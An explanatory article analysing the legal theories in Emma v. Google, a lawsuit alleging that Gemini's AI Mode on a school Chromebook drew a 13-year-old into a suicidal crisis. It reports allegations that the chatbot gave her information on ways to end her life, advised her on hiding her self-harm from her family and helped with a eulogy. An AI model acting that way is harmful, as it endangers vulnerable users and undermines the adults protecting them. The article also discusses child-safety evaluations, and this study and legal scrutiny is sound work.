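# The Legal Theories in Emma v. Google, the Lawsuit over Gemini on a School Chromebook

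## The lawsuit, its facts and its eight claims

*Emma v. Google* is a lawsuit over the AI features in Google's search engine. The parents of a 13-year-old girl from Charlotte, North Carolina, filed it in a California state court in November 2026. They allege that Gemini, Google's flagship AI model, drew their daughter into a psychiatric crisis over about three months and helped her plan her suicide. She reached Gemini through Google Search on a school laptop. Her parents stopped her in time. They are suing mainly under product-liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective goods. They also accuse Google of carelessness, concealment and breaking a new California law on chatbots.

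Almost everything the public knows about these events comes from the complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit. In it, the plaintiff (the person suing) alleges facts and makes legal claims based on them. She does not have to prove them at that stage, and the other side has not yet given its version. No court had ruled on any of the allegations when Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026), the fullest public summary of the complaint, appeared on November 6.

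### The alleged events

Emma's parents say that until late 2025 she was a straight-A seventh grader who played music, raced competitively and belonged to the Girl Scouts. She had no history of mental illness. Her school required her to use a Chromebook, a low-cost Google laptop common in American classrooms. The school had tried to keep chatbots off it by blocking Google's Gemini app and OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP.

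Google Search still worked, though, and by then it included AI Mode, a chatbot-like feature run on Gemini that lets users hold a continuing conversation. So a pupil who could not open the Gemini app could still chat with Gemini from the search page. According to the New York Times report on which Slashdot's *Parents Sue Google Over AI Safety Risks On School Chromebooks* (2026) is based, school administrators have complained that Google gave them no way to turn off AI Mode or AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above ordinary search results.

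Google's AI appeared one day in response to an ordinary search by Emma, who had not been looking for a chatbot, according to *Emma v. Google* (2026), the case page of EdTech Law Center, one of the two firms that represent her. She began using AI Mode heavily in December 2025, the month Google released a new model, Gemini 3 Flash, which her family alleges the company rushed out. Over January and February she chatted more often and came to believe that she had several major psychological disorders and that suicide was her only way out. By March she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with Gemini, in sessions that ran late into the night and resumed when she woke. Many of the messages concerned anxiety, depression and suicide, according to *Google AI in School Triggered Teen’s Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle.

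Her lawyers quote two of the messages. In one she wrote that "3 months ago i felt happy, then, things changed". In the other she asked the chatbot "how do i stop my addiction of asking ai random questions". The second also matters legally because, if the quotation is accurate, Emma told the product itself that she could not stop using it.

Most seriously, the family alleges that Gemini gave Emma information when she asked about ways to end her life, and advice on hiding her distress and self-harm from her parents, siblings and friends. On February 13, 2026, she began a Google document titled "Funeral". She returned to it over the following month with Gemini's help, which allegedly included advice on a eulogy.

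On March 17, 32 days after she started the document, the school's monitoring software flagged it and sent a crisis alert. Emma's mother, who was away from home that evening, logged into her daughter's school account and saw Emma typing a suicide note. Emma's father, who could reach her, intervened. The parents immediately took her for an emergency psychiatric evaluation, and she has gone to therapy every week since. They had not known that she could use Gemini, because she had access to it only through the school Chromebook. According to the complaint, no Google product ever issued an alert.

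Published accounts differ on how the warning reached the parents. AFP and the Times report that the school notified them. According to the lawyers' press release, the warning came from a former counsellor who had left the school nine months earlier but still received alerts because someone had set up the software wrongly. These accounts could both be true if the news reports treated the former counsellor as "the school". The lawyers' version is more awkward for the school because it makes the rescue partly a matter of luck.

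### The parties and the filing date

The girl appears in the court papers as Emma Doe and her parents as John and Jane Doe, pseudonyms that keep her psychiatric history from being linked to her real name. Because she is a minor, adults bring the lawsuit on her behalf. Her lawyers are Julie Liddell, Andrew Liddell and Beth Huddleston of the EdTech Law Center, which sues education-technology companies over harm to students, and Will Horowitz and Omar Qureshi of Qureshi Law, a Los Angeles trial firm.

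The defendants are Google LLC, which makes the products, and its parent company, Alphabet Inc. The school and the maker of the monitoring software are not defendants, although both are part of the story. The family filed the case, number 26CV507724, in the Superior Court of Santa Clara County, where Google has its headquarters. AFP called it the first known case to accuse Google of negligence over AI features on Chromebooks.

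The lawyers almost certainly filed the suit on Monday, November 2, the date given by AFP, the Times and Bot Mutiny. In their press release, dated Wednesday, November 4, they say they filed "today". But Law360, a legal news service, reports in *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* that the case moved to federal court that Wednesday, which fits a state filing two days earlier. The copy of the complaint on the lawyers' site also has a file name that combines November 4 with what looks like a federal docket number. The later date is probably that of the federal file and the public announcement.

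### Negligence and strict liability

Seven of the eight claims come from the general law of civil wrongs, and most of those rest on one of two ideas.

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care and harming someone as a result. To decide whether Google was negligent, a jury would consider what the company knew about the risks to teenagers, what it tested, and whether a sensible company with that knowledge would have offered AI Mode to a 13-year-old.

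Under strict liability, a manufacturer that sells a defective product must in principle pay for the injuries the product causes, however careful the manufacturer was. California's Supreme Court adopted this rule in 1963 in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, a case about a home workshop tool that threw a piece of wood at its owner's head. Justice Roger Traynor, quoted in SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, reasoned that the cost of such injuries should fall on the manufacturers and not on "the injured persons who are powerless to protect themselves". A company that expects to pay for injuries also has a motive to look for dangers before it sells a product.

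The law now recognises three grounds for strict liability. A manufacturing defect is a fault in a particular unit, such as a bottle with a cracked neck. A design defect is a flaw in the whole product line, present even when the factory makes every unit as planned. A failure to warn is the lack of an adequate warning about a risk that the maker knew or could have known about. Emma's family relies on design defect and failure to warn. They argue that Gemini was dangerous in the form Google intended, so a claim of manufacturing defect would make little sense.

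### The eight claims

Bot Mutiny lists all eight claims. The lawyers' case page groups them more loosely, under defective design, failure to warn, negligence, fraudulent concealment, infliction of emotional distress and the chatbot law, and the two lists agree. To win on a claim, the family has to persuade a jury that each part of it is more likely true than not:

1. Strict liability for design defect: the design of Google's AI product was defective, and the defect was a substantial cause of Emma's injury.
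2. Strict liability for failure to warn: the product carried a risk that Google knew of or could have known of, ordinary users would not have recognised it, and the lack of an adequate warning led to the injury.
3. Negligent design: a reasonably careful company would have designed the product differently, and Google's failure to do so harmed Emma.
4. Negligent failure to warn: Google knew or should have known of the danger, and a reasonably careful company would have warned users about it.
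5. General negligence: Google owed Emma a duty of reasonable care, broke that duty in some way, and harmed her by doing so.
6. Fraudulent concealment: Google deliberately hid an important fact that it had a duty to disclose, and the family would have acted differently had they known it.
7. Negligent infliction of emotional distress: Google's carelessness caused Emma serious emotional suffering.
8. Breach of California's companion chatbot law: AI Mode is the kind of system that the law regulates, Google broke one of the law's requirements, and Emma suffered an injury because of it.

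The claims overlap on purpose. Plaintiffs commonly plead the same facts under several legal theories because they cannot know which one a judge will accept, though they can collect only once for the same injury. The claims can fail for different reasons. If a court decides that a chatbot is not legally a "product", both strict-liability claims fail, but the general negligence claim can survive because it does not require a product. If the evidence shows that Google tested Gemini carefully and acted on what it found, the negligence claims weaken, while the strict-liability claim over the design is much less affected.

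Concealment is probably the hardest of the eight claims to prove. The family must show what people at Google knew and that they meant to hide it, and federal courts require a plaintiff who alleges fraud to give specifics from the start. The family's lawyers allege that Google's top leaders knew, and they name chief executive Sundar Pichai and co-founder Sergey Brin. The claim is also harder because the parents say they did not know Emma had access to Gemini. They will have to explain how a franker statement from Google about Gemini's dangers would have reached them and changed what they did.

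The emotional-distress claim adds less to the lawsuit than a separate wrong would, because California courts treat it as a form of negligence. The lawyers present it as Emma's claim. Her mother, who watched the note appear on a screen, might also seek damages, but California lets relatives recover for witnessing an injury only under narrow conditions, including that they were present at the scene.

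The chatbot law took effect in January 2026, after Emma's heavy use had begun, so the claim under that law can cover only what happened from then on. That period includes the "Funeral" document and the weeks with the most messages.

### An injury case, not a wrongful-death case

Most of the well-known suits against chatbot companies follow a death. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine are suing OpenAI over their son's suicide. Joel Gavalas, a Florida father, is suing Google over the suicide of his 36-year-old son Jonathan in October 2025. *Google Sued Over Gemini AI Chatbot’s Alleged Role in Man’s Suicide* (Agraz, 2026) describes an intense relationship between Jonathan and Gemini before his death. Fortune (2026) called the Gavalas suit the first of its kind to target Gemini.

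Mealey's *Father Claims Gemini Encouraged Son’s Delusion, Suicide* (2026) describes that suit as a "survival and wrongful death complaint", a phrase that covers two kinds of claim. In a wrongful-death claim, relatives sue over their own losses, such as financial support and companionship. In a survival claim, the dead person's estate carries on the case that the person could have brought if alive. Emma needs neither because she is suing over her own injury, and the damages would cover things like her treatment and suffering.

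Because Emma survived, she can testify about what she read and why she kept going back, which no one can do for Jonathan Gavalas. Google's lawyers can also question her, and will probably ask for her therapy records. Her family has to prove how badly Gemini hurt her rather than that it caused a death, and Google can dispute both the severity of the injury and how much of it would have happened anyway.

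### Google's response and the missing records

Google has said little in public about the case. Its spokesperson Jose Castaneda told AFP that the company was reviewing the claims and that "we take this very seriously". Google also says AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm and against attempts to get around those safeguards. Andrew Liddell answered that Emma "was able to keep going back over and over" and that the safeguards were obviously insufficient. The two positions can both be true, since a safeguard can work on a single message and still fail at some point over thousands of messages.

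Google's usual first step in court would be a motion to dismiss, a request to end the case early. The judge assumes for the motion that the factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid legal claim. Google and Alphabet filed one against the Gavalas suit in May 2026. They argued that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not a suitable target for product-liability claims, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). Such an argument needs no evidence about what the chatbot wrote. If a case survives the motion, the two sides can use discovery to force each other to hand over documents.

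The full chat records are the most important documents in Emma's case, and they are not public. The family alleges that Google lets people with ordinary consumer accounts read complete transcripts of their AI conversations but withholds transcripts for student accounts from both schools and parents. The lawyers' press release quotes Emma's messages but none of Gemini's replies, and most of the eight claims depend on what those replies were.

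## The claim that Google released a defective design too soon

Two of the family's eight claims, strict liability for a design defect and negligent design, concern how Google designed AI Mode. The allegation of a rushed release matters mainly to the negligence claim. The analysis below assumes that a court will treat a chatbot as a product and apply California law, though Google can contest both assumptions.

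### California's two tests for a design defect

The tests come from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader on sloping ground at a building site when the load began to shift. He jumped out, and a falling piece of timber hit him. He argued that the loader should have had a roll bar, seat belts, and side supports that would keep it from tipping. The California Supreme Court held that an injured person can prove a defective design in either of two ways.

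Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it as intended or in another way the maker could foresee. Under the risk-benefit test, a design can be defective even if it meets those expectations, since consumers may not know how much safer the product could have been. The jury weighs the design's dangers against its benefits, considering how serious and how likely the possible injury is, whether a safer design was feasible, and what costs and drawbacks that design would have had.

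The burden of proof shifts to the maker only under the risk-benefit test. The injured person must first show that the design was a substantial cause of the injury. The maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court shifted the burden because the maker holds most of the evidence about what was feasible and what it would have cost. This would help Emma's family a good deal, because Google has the test results, engineering records and chat logs. If the evidence on risks and benefits were evenly balanced, Google would lose on that question.

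*Soule v. General Motors* (1994) limited the consumer-expectations test to cases where jurors can judge a design from common experience, such as when a car explodes at a traffic light. Terri Soule injured her ankles when another car struck her Camaro and a front wheel broke loose, pushing the floor into her feet. The court held that jurors could not judge this failure by ordinary expectations, because people do not learn from everyday driving how a wheel assembly should behave in a particular crash.

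### What users expect of a search engine

Emma's lawyers would probably prefer the consumer-expectations test because it is simpler. Parents expect a search engine on a school laptop to find web pages, not to help a 13-year-old plan her funeral. According to the New York Times report on Slashdot, the complaint alleges that Emma searched for "what is a suicide note" and told the AI "I am planning my own funeral". If the chat records show that Gemini helped with the plans, jurors could find the product unsafe without hearing from a software expert.

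Google would rely on *Soule*. Why a language model gives a particular reply and how well its safeguards work over thousands of messages are technical questions. Chatbots inside search engines were also new in 2025, and the public may not have had a settled idea of how safe they should be. A California appeals court used similar reasoning in *Pruitt v. General Motors* (1999), when it refused to apply the consumer expectations test to an airbag that inflated in a low-speed crash.

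The family attacks three features of the design, and the test suits some better than others. It works best for the claim that conversations could continue through a crisis, since most people have a view on how a person or a product should respond to a suicidal child. It works less well for the missing off switch. A parent whose child's school had blocked Gemini might reasonably expect it to be out of reach, but that expectation concerns who controls the product, while the alleged injury came from the chats. The test works worst for the lack of an alert to adults, because search engines have not usually told parents what their children look up, and few people would have expected Google to do so.

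### A switch for schools under the risk-benefit test

The risk-benefit test is better suited to the missing switch. The lawyers could propose a setting that lets administrators turn off AI Mode and AI Overviews for pupils while leaving ordinary search on.

The family would first have to connect the missing switch to the injury. Emma could reach Gemini only through her school account, and the school had already blocked the Gemini app and ChatGPT, so it would very probably have used the switch had it existed. It would be harder to prove that the chats caused her crisis. If the family proved both, Google would have to justify the design.

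The possible injury is a child's death. Its likelihood is uncertain because nobody outside Google can say how many pupils have had chats like Emma's, but many children are exposed. Common Sense Media's *Google Search*, a 2026 assessment by an American non-profit that rates media and technology for families, cites the group's own survey finding that 75% of American teens and tweens use AI answers in search results. It also cites a government estimate that roughly 3.5 million high school students seriously consider suicide each year.

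Google's main argument would be that it wasn't feasible to let schools turn off the AI and keep the search engine. It still doesn't offer that option, and an executive told the Times that this is because "search and AI are deeply integrated". But Google ran its search engine without these AI answers until 2024, and the product still sometimes leaves them out. When testers at Common Sense Media typed certain sensitive prompts into AI Mode, they got a plain list of links. Schools could also already switch the Gemini app and YouTube on or off for different grades. Deep integration may make a switch hard to add now, but Google chose to integrate the two and could have planned for a switch at the time.

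Google would have to produce its own figures on cost. The main drawback of a switch is that some pupils would lose AI help with their schoolwork. Google spokesman Davis Thomson told Education Week (2026) that the features are "an incredibly useful way for kids and teens to learn", but every school that wanted that benefit could keep it. Andrew Liddell, one of the family's lawyers, has asked for more than a switch, telling AFP in a report carried by BNN Bloomberg that schools should keep Search off until Google removes AI Mode or makes it safe for every student. The switch is the easier design to defend in court because a jury would not have to decide whether AI search is worth having at all. Unless Google has unpublished engineering evidence, it would probably struggle to justify leaving the switch out.

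Google announced a cruder switch on November 3, the day after the family sued. Ortutay (2026), in *Google will cut off search access for students*, reported for the Associated Press that Search and Google's AI tools would be off for school pupils until administrators turned them on, and that schools that refused the AI tools would also lose Search. Criticism of Google's AI in schools had been growing since August, so the timing does not show that the lawsuit prompted the change.

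Whether a jury would hear about a later design change depends partly on which court has the case. California's courts allow such evidence in strict-liability cases. Federal courts do not allow it as proof of a defect, but they can admit it to show that a safer design was feasible if the maker disputes that. Google would therefore risk letting the evidence in if it argued in federal court that no switch was possible.

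### Alerts and crisis stops

An alert to adults was clearly feasible, since the school's monitoring software sent one. But an alert has greater drawbacks than the switch. False alarms would be common, some pupils would stop asking for help if they knew an adult might read the question, and the alert only works if it reaches the right person. The lawyers themselves say that Emma's alert went to a former counsellor.

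Google could also make AI Mode end a conversation and show a fixed crisis message when a pupil mentions suicide. It already puts a crisis support box in traditional search results, and Common Sense Media considers a vetted resource like that safer than text the AI writes. However, a child in distress might feel shut out, and could open another chat. Emma allegedly kept returning for months, so the block would have had to carry over between sessions to help her.

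### KORA's tests of the model

The family's published evidence that Gemini 3 Flash was dangerous comes from KORA, a non-profit initiative that tests how AI models treat children. According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint cites KORA's findings that Gemini 3 Flash scored 33% lower on safety than the model before it and handled teenagers' mental health problems appropriately 7% of the time.

KORA has published its method and its code. The researchers list 25 risks, such as mishandling a mental health problem or helping a child cheat. They combine each risk with three age groups and ten reasons a child might have for starting the chat, which gives 750 combinations. An AI model writes eight short outlines for each combination, for a total of 6,000, and other models expand them into scenarios. Then an AI model, not a real child, plays the child and exchanges three messages and replies with the model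 under test. Another AI model grades the conversation as failing, adequate or exemplary.

Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports KORA's results for models from nine companies. On average, a model failed in nearly half of the scenarios. The median score was 75% for Anthropic's models, 55% for OpenAI's and 13% for Mistral's. Google's models were also among the weaker ones. Models scored only 28% on handling mental health. The Gemini 3 models did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, which fits the complaint's claim of a decline.

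Herlin gives no separate score for Gemini 3 Flash, and both of the complaint's figures should be read with care. A 33% drop could mean a fall of 33 points or a fall of a third, such as from 60 to 40. The 7% may rest on few conversations. The lawyers at EdTech Law Center write in their press release that the model failed dozens of measures of "youth mental health mishandling" and passed only three. If the 7% describes those same results, there were about 43 in total. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%, which is still below the 28% for models in general.

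A bigger problem for the family is that KORA tested the bare model, not AI Mode. Its software sends messages to the model through a programming interface and, in the standard test, does not mention the user's age. AI Mode combines a model with Google's own instructions, web results and safety filters, which might make it much safer than the bare model.

KORA has a separate test for finished products. KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* reports on 1,144 conversations run through the real interfaces of 11 apps, and 47% of the conversations got a failing grade. It gives no score for AI Mode. It also warns that its chats are too short to show what weeks of use can do, and that a low score points to a risk without proving harm to any one child. Emma's chats allegedly went on for months, so a test of three-message chats could also understate the danger she faced.

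One of KORA's findings does help the family with the risk-benefit test, because it suggests an alternative design. Herlin reports that every model improved when the researchers told it that the user was a child of a certain age. The average gain was 26 points, and 14 on psychological and emotional safety. Google has good reason to think that the user of a school account is a child, and telling the model so would cost almost nothing. Yet Common Sense Media found that Google gives everyone under 18 the same version of Search. In the tests on drugs and alcohol, the testers saw no sign that the AI features recognized the user as a minor.

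### How well AI Mode's safeguards work

Google says that AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm, and the best public test partly supports that claim. From May to July 2026, researchers at Common Sense Media used Google's AI search features on accounts set up for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old. They picked out 214 prompts that clearly called for a crisis line or a medical referral. AI Mode gave one 77% of the time, compared with 58% for AI Overviews. When the prompts expressed suicidal thoughts, AI Mode did so 96% of the time. Google disputed the broader findings and told Education Week that it could not reproduce many of them.

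Common Sense Media's 96% and KORA's 7% measure different things. KORA's judge graded the whole conversation, while Common Sense Media counted whether a referral appeared, so a reply that gave a hotline number and then helped with a eulogy could have counted as a success. Even a 4% failure rate could mean many misses for Emma, who was allegedly sending thousands of messages a month, many of them about anxiety, depression and suicide. The tests also began two months after her parents intervened, by which time Google may have changed AI Mode, and they used family accounts, not school ones.

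### Haste and knowledge

Under strict liability, jurors judge the design with hindsight, so Google could lose even if it had spent years testing and had not known of the danger. For negligent design, they would judge Google's care by what it knew or should have known at the time, and the family would bear the burden of proof throughout.

According to Bot Mutiny, the family's complaint alleges that Sundar Pichai and Sergey Brin ordered that Gemini be put throughout Google's products, and that Google then released Gemini 3 Flash months ahead of schedule. The family's lawyers also allege that Google's leaders knew the model was dangerous and wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

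The public evidence for a rushed release is thin. *Gemini 3 Flash*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's model database, gives the release date as December 17, 2025. That was about a month after the larger Gemini 3 Pro, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 3 Flash model outperforms GPT-5.2 in some benchmarks*. Companies often release a smaller model soon after a larger one, so the gap is weak evidence of what Google had planned or whether it cut its testing short. The date also limits the claim about this model. Emma began using AI Mode heavily at some point that December, and an older model presumably wrote any replies she got before the 17th.

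There is even less evidence of what Google's leaders knew. Herlin cites a survey from February 2026, so KORA's article came out well after the release. Its results may help show that the model was unsafe, which is what matters for strict liability, but they cannot show what Pichai or Brin knew in December. The accounts of the complaint published so far mention no internal email or test result that would. Google could also point to John Koetsier's *Gemini 3 Just Scored 100% On A Critical Test*, which reports that Gemini 3 was the first model to get full marks on CARE, a test of how chatbots respond to people in a self-harm crisis, though that score may be for Gemini 3 Pro and not Flash.

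Google can be negligent if it should have known of the danger, even if it did not. A test like KORA's is cheap to run, and a careful company would probably try something similar before offering a model to schoolchildren. If Google ran such a test, bad results would have put it on notice of the danger, while good results would give it a strong defence. If it never tested how the model treated children, the family can argue that it was careless.

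Google's age limit on the separate Gemini app may help the family's claim. Ortutay writes that until August 2026 Google let schools turn the app on only for students aged 18 or over. If so, Google was keeping younger pupils off the Gemini app while a 13-year-old could use Gemini through Search on the same laptop. The family could argue that the company had already recognised the risk. Google might answer that the age limit had other purposes, such as privacy.

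Knowledge matters most for punitive damages, which a court adds to punish a defendant. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, which is a higher standard than the rest of the case requires. Malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. When the defendant is a corporation, the family must tie that disregard to an officer, director or managing agent. This is probably one reason the lawyers name Pichai, who is chief executive, and Brin, who sits on Alphabet's board.

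In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeal court upheld punitive damages of $3.5 million against Ford after a Pinto was hit from behind and caught fire, severely burning a 13-year-old passenger. Ford had developed the Pinto on a hurried schedule, but the most damaging evidence showed that its managers knew from crash tests that the fuel tank was vulnerable and sold the car without inexpensive fixes. Emma's lawyers would need similar evidence from Google's files, such as a bad test result that reached senior managers before they approved the release.

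## The claim that Google failed to warn parents and schools

Emma's family brings failure-to-warn claims against Google under both strict liability and negligence, and separately accuses it of hiding the danger on purpose. A warning would have cost Google less than redesigning its search engine. But the family must show that somebody would have read the warning and acted on it.

### Risks that a maker could have known about

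The California Supreme Court set the state's rule in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991). Carl Anderson, an electrician, blamed his lung disease on asbestos at the Long Beach Naval Shipyard, where he worked from 1941 to 1976. The asbestos manufacturers wanted to show that nobody could have known of the danger when they sold their products. Anderson objected that strict liability should not depend on how careful the manufacturer was.

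The court agreed with the manufacturers that a maker is strictly liable for failing to warn only if the risk was known, or knowable from the best generally accepted science, when it made and distributed the product. "How can one warn of something that is unknowable?" the court asked. For negligence, the test is whether a reasonably prudent maker would have known of the risk and warned about it.

If a manufacturer's own tests look reassuring but other scientists have found a danger, a prudent manufacturer might decide not to warn, and would not be negligent. It could still be strictly liable, because users are entitled to choose whether to avoid the product or use it more carefully. Justice Stanley Mosk, who dissented in part, thought the distinction between negligence and strict liability often made little difference in practice, since under either theory the manufacturer must have known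 or been able to know of the risk.

KORA published its poor results for Gemini after the release, so the family needs earlier evidence of what was knowable, and some exists. In May 2025, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Google in a letter to stop offering Gemini to children under 13, according to EPIC's *Advocates and child development experts urge Google to halt Gemini AI chatbot* (2025). That August, the Raine family sued OpenAI over their son's suicide. But a campaign letter and an unproven lawsuit are not scientific knowledge, and the letter concerned younger children. The family will probably need expert witnesses on what researchers understood by December.

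The claim depends heavily on how broadly the court defines the risk. Google could more easily have known that long chats with an AI might harm a distressed teenager than that this particular model was worse than the last one. The family could also argue that, because AI Mode is supplied continuously rather than sold once, Google had to warn of any risk it could have discovered up to March 2026.

### The warnings that Emma, her parents and the school needed

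Emma needed a warning inside AI Mode before her first long conversation. According to her family, Google should have warned her that the chatbot could not diagnose mental illness, might reinforce her worst thoughts, and might be hard to stop using. EdTech Law Center quotes her writing that "i probably fit the criteria for inpatient at psych ward". A general notice that AI makes mistakes would not have addressed this danger, because a child convinced that she is ill has no reason to think the diagnosis is one of the mistakes.

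Her parents needed to know that her school account came with a chatbot. According to the Times report on Slashdot, the complaint accuses Google of turning on AI features by default for some students without their parents' knowledge or permission. The school needed to know that students could still use Gemini through Search even if it blocked the Gemini app, and that long conversations could endanger a vulnerable student.

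Google's public guidance fell well short of this. On March 13, 2026, four days before Emma's crisis, its help page for school administrators, *Control access to Google services by age*, listed Search Labs, Google's programme for experimental search features, as unavailable to pupils under 18. It listed AI Overviews as available to them in some countries. The page did not mention AI Mode or any risk to mental health.

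This could have misled even a careful administrator. Google launched AI Mode as a Search Labs experiment in March 2025 and opened it to American users generally that May, but some people still associated it with Labs. In *Feature Request*, an undated post on a Google forum, an administrator who had blocked the Gemini app asked for a way to block AI Mode too. Someone replied that AI Mode was a Search Labs feature, which administrators could not control. Anyone who believed that and then read the help page would have concluded that pupils could not open AI Mode.

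Google may have emailed schools fuller notices, which would come out in discovery. But it has not always told schools about changes in advance. In 2026 it turned on Gemini by default in its Classroom app for schools that already allowed certain Gemini tools, and several administrators learned of this only afterwards, according to Common Sense Media's *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*.

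No published account of the lawsuit mentions a notice from Google to parents. A basic notice would not have been hard to write. Common Sense Media's *How to Help Kids Stay Safe with Google's AI Search* (July 2026) told parents that Search now contained AI answers that they could not turn off and that might be inaccurate or unsafe for children.

### Whether a warning would have changed anything

The family will find it hardest to show that a warning would have changed Emma's own behavior. Common Sense Media's testers found that AI Mode nearly always offered a crisis referral when a prompt expressed suicidal thoughts. If Emma saw such messages and kept using the chatbot, Google will argue that she would have ignored a warning too. The family's best answer is that a warning in December would have reached her before she came to depend on the chatbot. She also later asked it how to stop, which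 suggests that she might have listened to advice about stopping.

The parents' ignorance of Emma's access mostly helps them on this claim. A warning would have told them about it, and Google cannot easily argue that they already knew the risk and accepted it. The harder question is what they would have done after a warning. They could not switch off AI Mode, and Emma needed the laptop for school, but they could have talked to her, kept the laptop out of her room at night, or checked her school account, which her mother was able to open on March 17.

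The parents acted at once that evening, but they had just heard that their daughter was in "imminent danger", and almost any parent would respond to that. A parent could much more easily overlook a paragraph about AI features in a bundle of school forms, especially when their child seems happy and is doing well.

The family's best evidence on causation probably comes from the school, because it had already blocked the Gemini app and ChatGPT. The school could not have removed only AI Mode, but it could have written to parents, or blocked Google's search page and sent pupils to another search engine. Blocking Google.com also removes ordinary search results, according to eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists*. The family would need someone from the school to testify that it would have accepted that loss, and school officials may be reluctant to discuss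 what they could have done differently.

### Whether warning the school would have been enough

Google could argue that the school was its customer and the right way to reach families. It argued similarly in a 2025 privacy lawsuit that it did not need parents' consent to collect pupils' data because schools had consented, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss edtech privacy suit for collecting K-12 students' data* (2025).

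The rule for warnings passed through a middleman comes from the California Supreme Court's decision in *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016). William Webb handled asbestos cement pipe at work in the 1970s and later developed a fatal cancer. Special Electric had brokered sales of asbestos to the pipe's manufacturer, Johns-Manville, and argued that it did not have to warn a company that already knew about the danger.

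The California Supreme Court accepted that a supplier can sometimes leave the warning to an intermediary. The supplier must prove either that it adequately warned the intermediary or that it knew this buyer was expert enough to be aware of the specific danger, and that it actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn the people at risk. HarrisMartin's *Calif. Supreme Court Adopts Sophisticated Intermediary Doctrine* reports that Special Electric still lost because it had not shown that it relied on Johns-Manville to give the warning.

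Google would struggle with the first requirement unless it has notices that are not yet public. Johns-Manville had known about the hazards of asbestos since the 1930s and had its own research department. A school district has nothing comparable for language models. Emma's school evidently had some objection to chatbots, but the reason may have been cheating, which schools also block them to prevent. Even if the school knew that AI Mode existed, it would not necessarily have known that it might draw a child into a psychiatric crisis.

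Whether Google reasonably relied on the school depends on how serious the danger was, how likely the school was to pass the warning on, and whether Google could have warned users itself. In *Webb*, the court discussed an earlier case about ski bindings that did not release properly with certain boots. The manufacturer had warned the rental shop and taught it how to treat the boots, and had no effective way to reach individual skiers. An appeals court held that the manufacturer had done enough.

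Google was in a different position with Emma, because it controlled the screen she was reading and could have put a warning there. Her school, unlike the rental shop, could not fix the problem without giving up the product. Google's argument is much stronger when applied to the parents, because it may not have known who they were, while the school could easily write to them. If Google had clearly warned the school, a jury might well find that it had done enough to warn the parents but not Emma.

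The school's conduct could reduce what Google pays even if this defence fails. California juries can assign a share of the fault to someone the plaintiff has not sued, and defendants generally pay only their own share of the damages for pain and suffering. The jury in Webb's case assigned 49% of the fault to Johns-Manville and 18% to Special Electric.

### Warnings before use and alerts during a crisis

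The family also complains that no Google product alerted an adult as Emma's condition worsened. Legally, this is closer to a design claim than to a failure to warn. An alert requires software that can recognise a crisis in one child's messages and contact the right person, while a warning tells users about a general risk in advance. The court in *Webb* described a design defect as the absence of "a critical feature needed to ensure safe use", and a missing alert fits that description well.

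The label affects what each side has to prove. The intermediary defence applies only to failures to warn, so Google could not use it against a claim that AI Mode should have had an alert system. The consumer-expectations test suits a missing alert poorly, but if the court allowed it, the family would not have to prove that the danger was knowable, a point Justice Allen Broussard made about the test in his separate opinion in *Anderson*.

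A crisis message shown to Emma during a chat is partly a warning and partly a design feature, because its wording warns her but the product's design determines whether it appears at the right moment. In KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*, the bioethicist Guadalupe Hayes-Mota asks who decides what happens when a crisis appears and whether developers follow clinically validated guidelines. Both questions concern how Google built and tested the product, so better wording on a help page would not resolve them.

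### Fraudulent concealment

The family must prove that Google hid an important fact it had a duty to disclose, and that it meant to deceive them. They must also prove that they did not know the fact, and that hiding it harmed them because they would have acted differently had they known.

The duty to disclose may be the biggest obstacle. California courts usually require some dealings between the two sides, unless they have a special relationship of trust, such as lawyer and client. If there were dealings, the duty can arise when the company alone knows the fact, actively hides it, or tells a misleading half-truth. In *Bigler-Engler v. Breg* (2017), an appeal court reversed a concealment verdict against the maker of a cold-therapy device because the injured patient got it through her doctor and had no dealings with the manufacturer. Google will probably say it dealt with the school, not Emma's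 parents. The family can answer that Google served Emma directly, day after day, through an account it ran.

Federal courts also apply Rule 9(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which requires a plaintiff to describe the circumstances of a fraud "with particularity". This usually means stating who did what, when, where and how, although the plaintiff can allege knowledge and intent in general terms. An omission has no specific time or place, so some federal judges in California ask the plaintiff to state what the company left out and where it should have disclosed it.

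The family has named Pichai and Brin and pointed to the December release. The family could cite the help page for administrators as the place of the omission, since Google told schools there about Search Labs and AI Overviews but not AI Mode. However, there is no sign that Emma's parents ever saw that page.

### The missing chat records

The lawsuit alleges that Google withholds AI transcripts from student accounts, though ordinary users can see theirs. This may give the family's claim a more specific factual basis. On this theory, Google hid from the adults around Emma that she was talking to Gemini about suicide. Her parents would very probably have acted if they had known, but they would first have needed a reason to look at the transcripts.

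Google may have a more innocent explanation. There may have been no saved history for Emma's parents to find, and Google could defend that as protecting children's privacy. If a school turns off the Search service for its accounts, pupils can still use AI Overviews but nothing goes into their account history, according to Google's *Turn Search and Assistant on or off for users*. Google's *History and Personalization in Search services for Workspace for Education users* notes that an older setting for saving activity, Web & App Activity, is not available to pupils under 18. It also describes a new setting, due to start rolling out in November 2026, that saves searches and AI responses to school accounts. Even the new setting would be an unreliable safeguard for parents, since pupils can delete their history or stop saving it.

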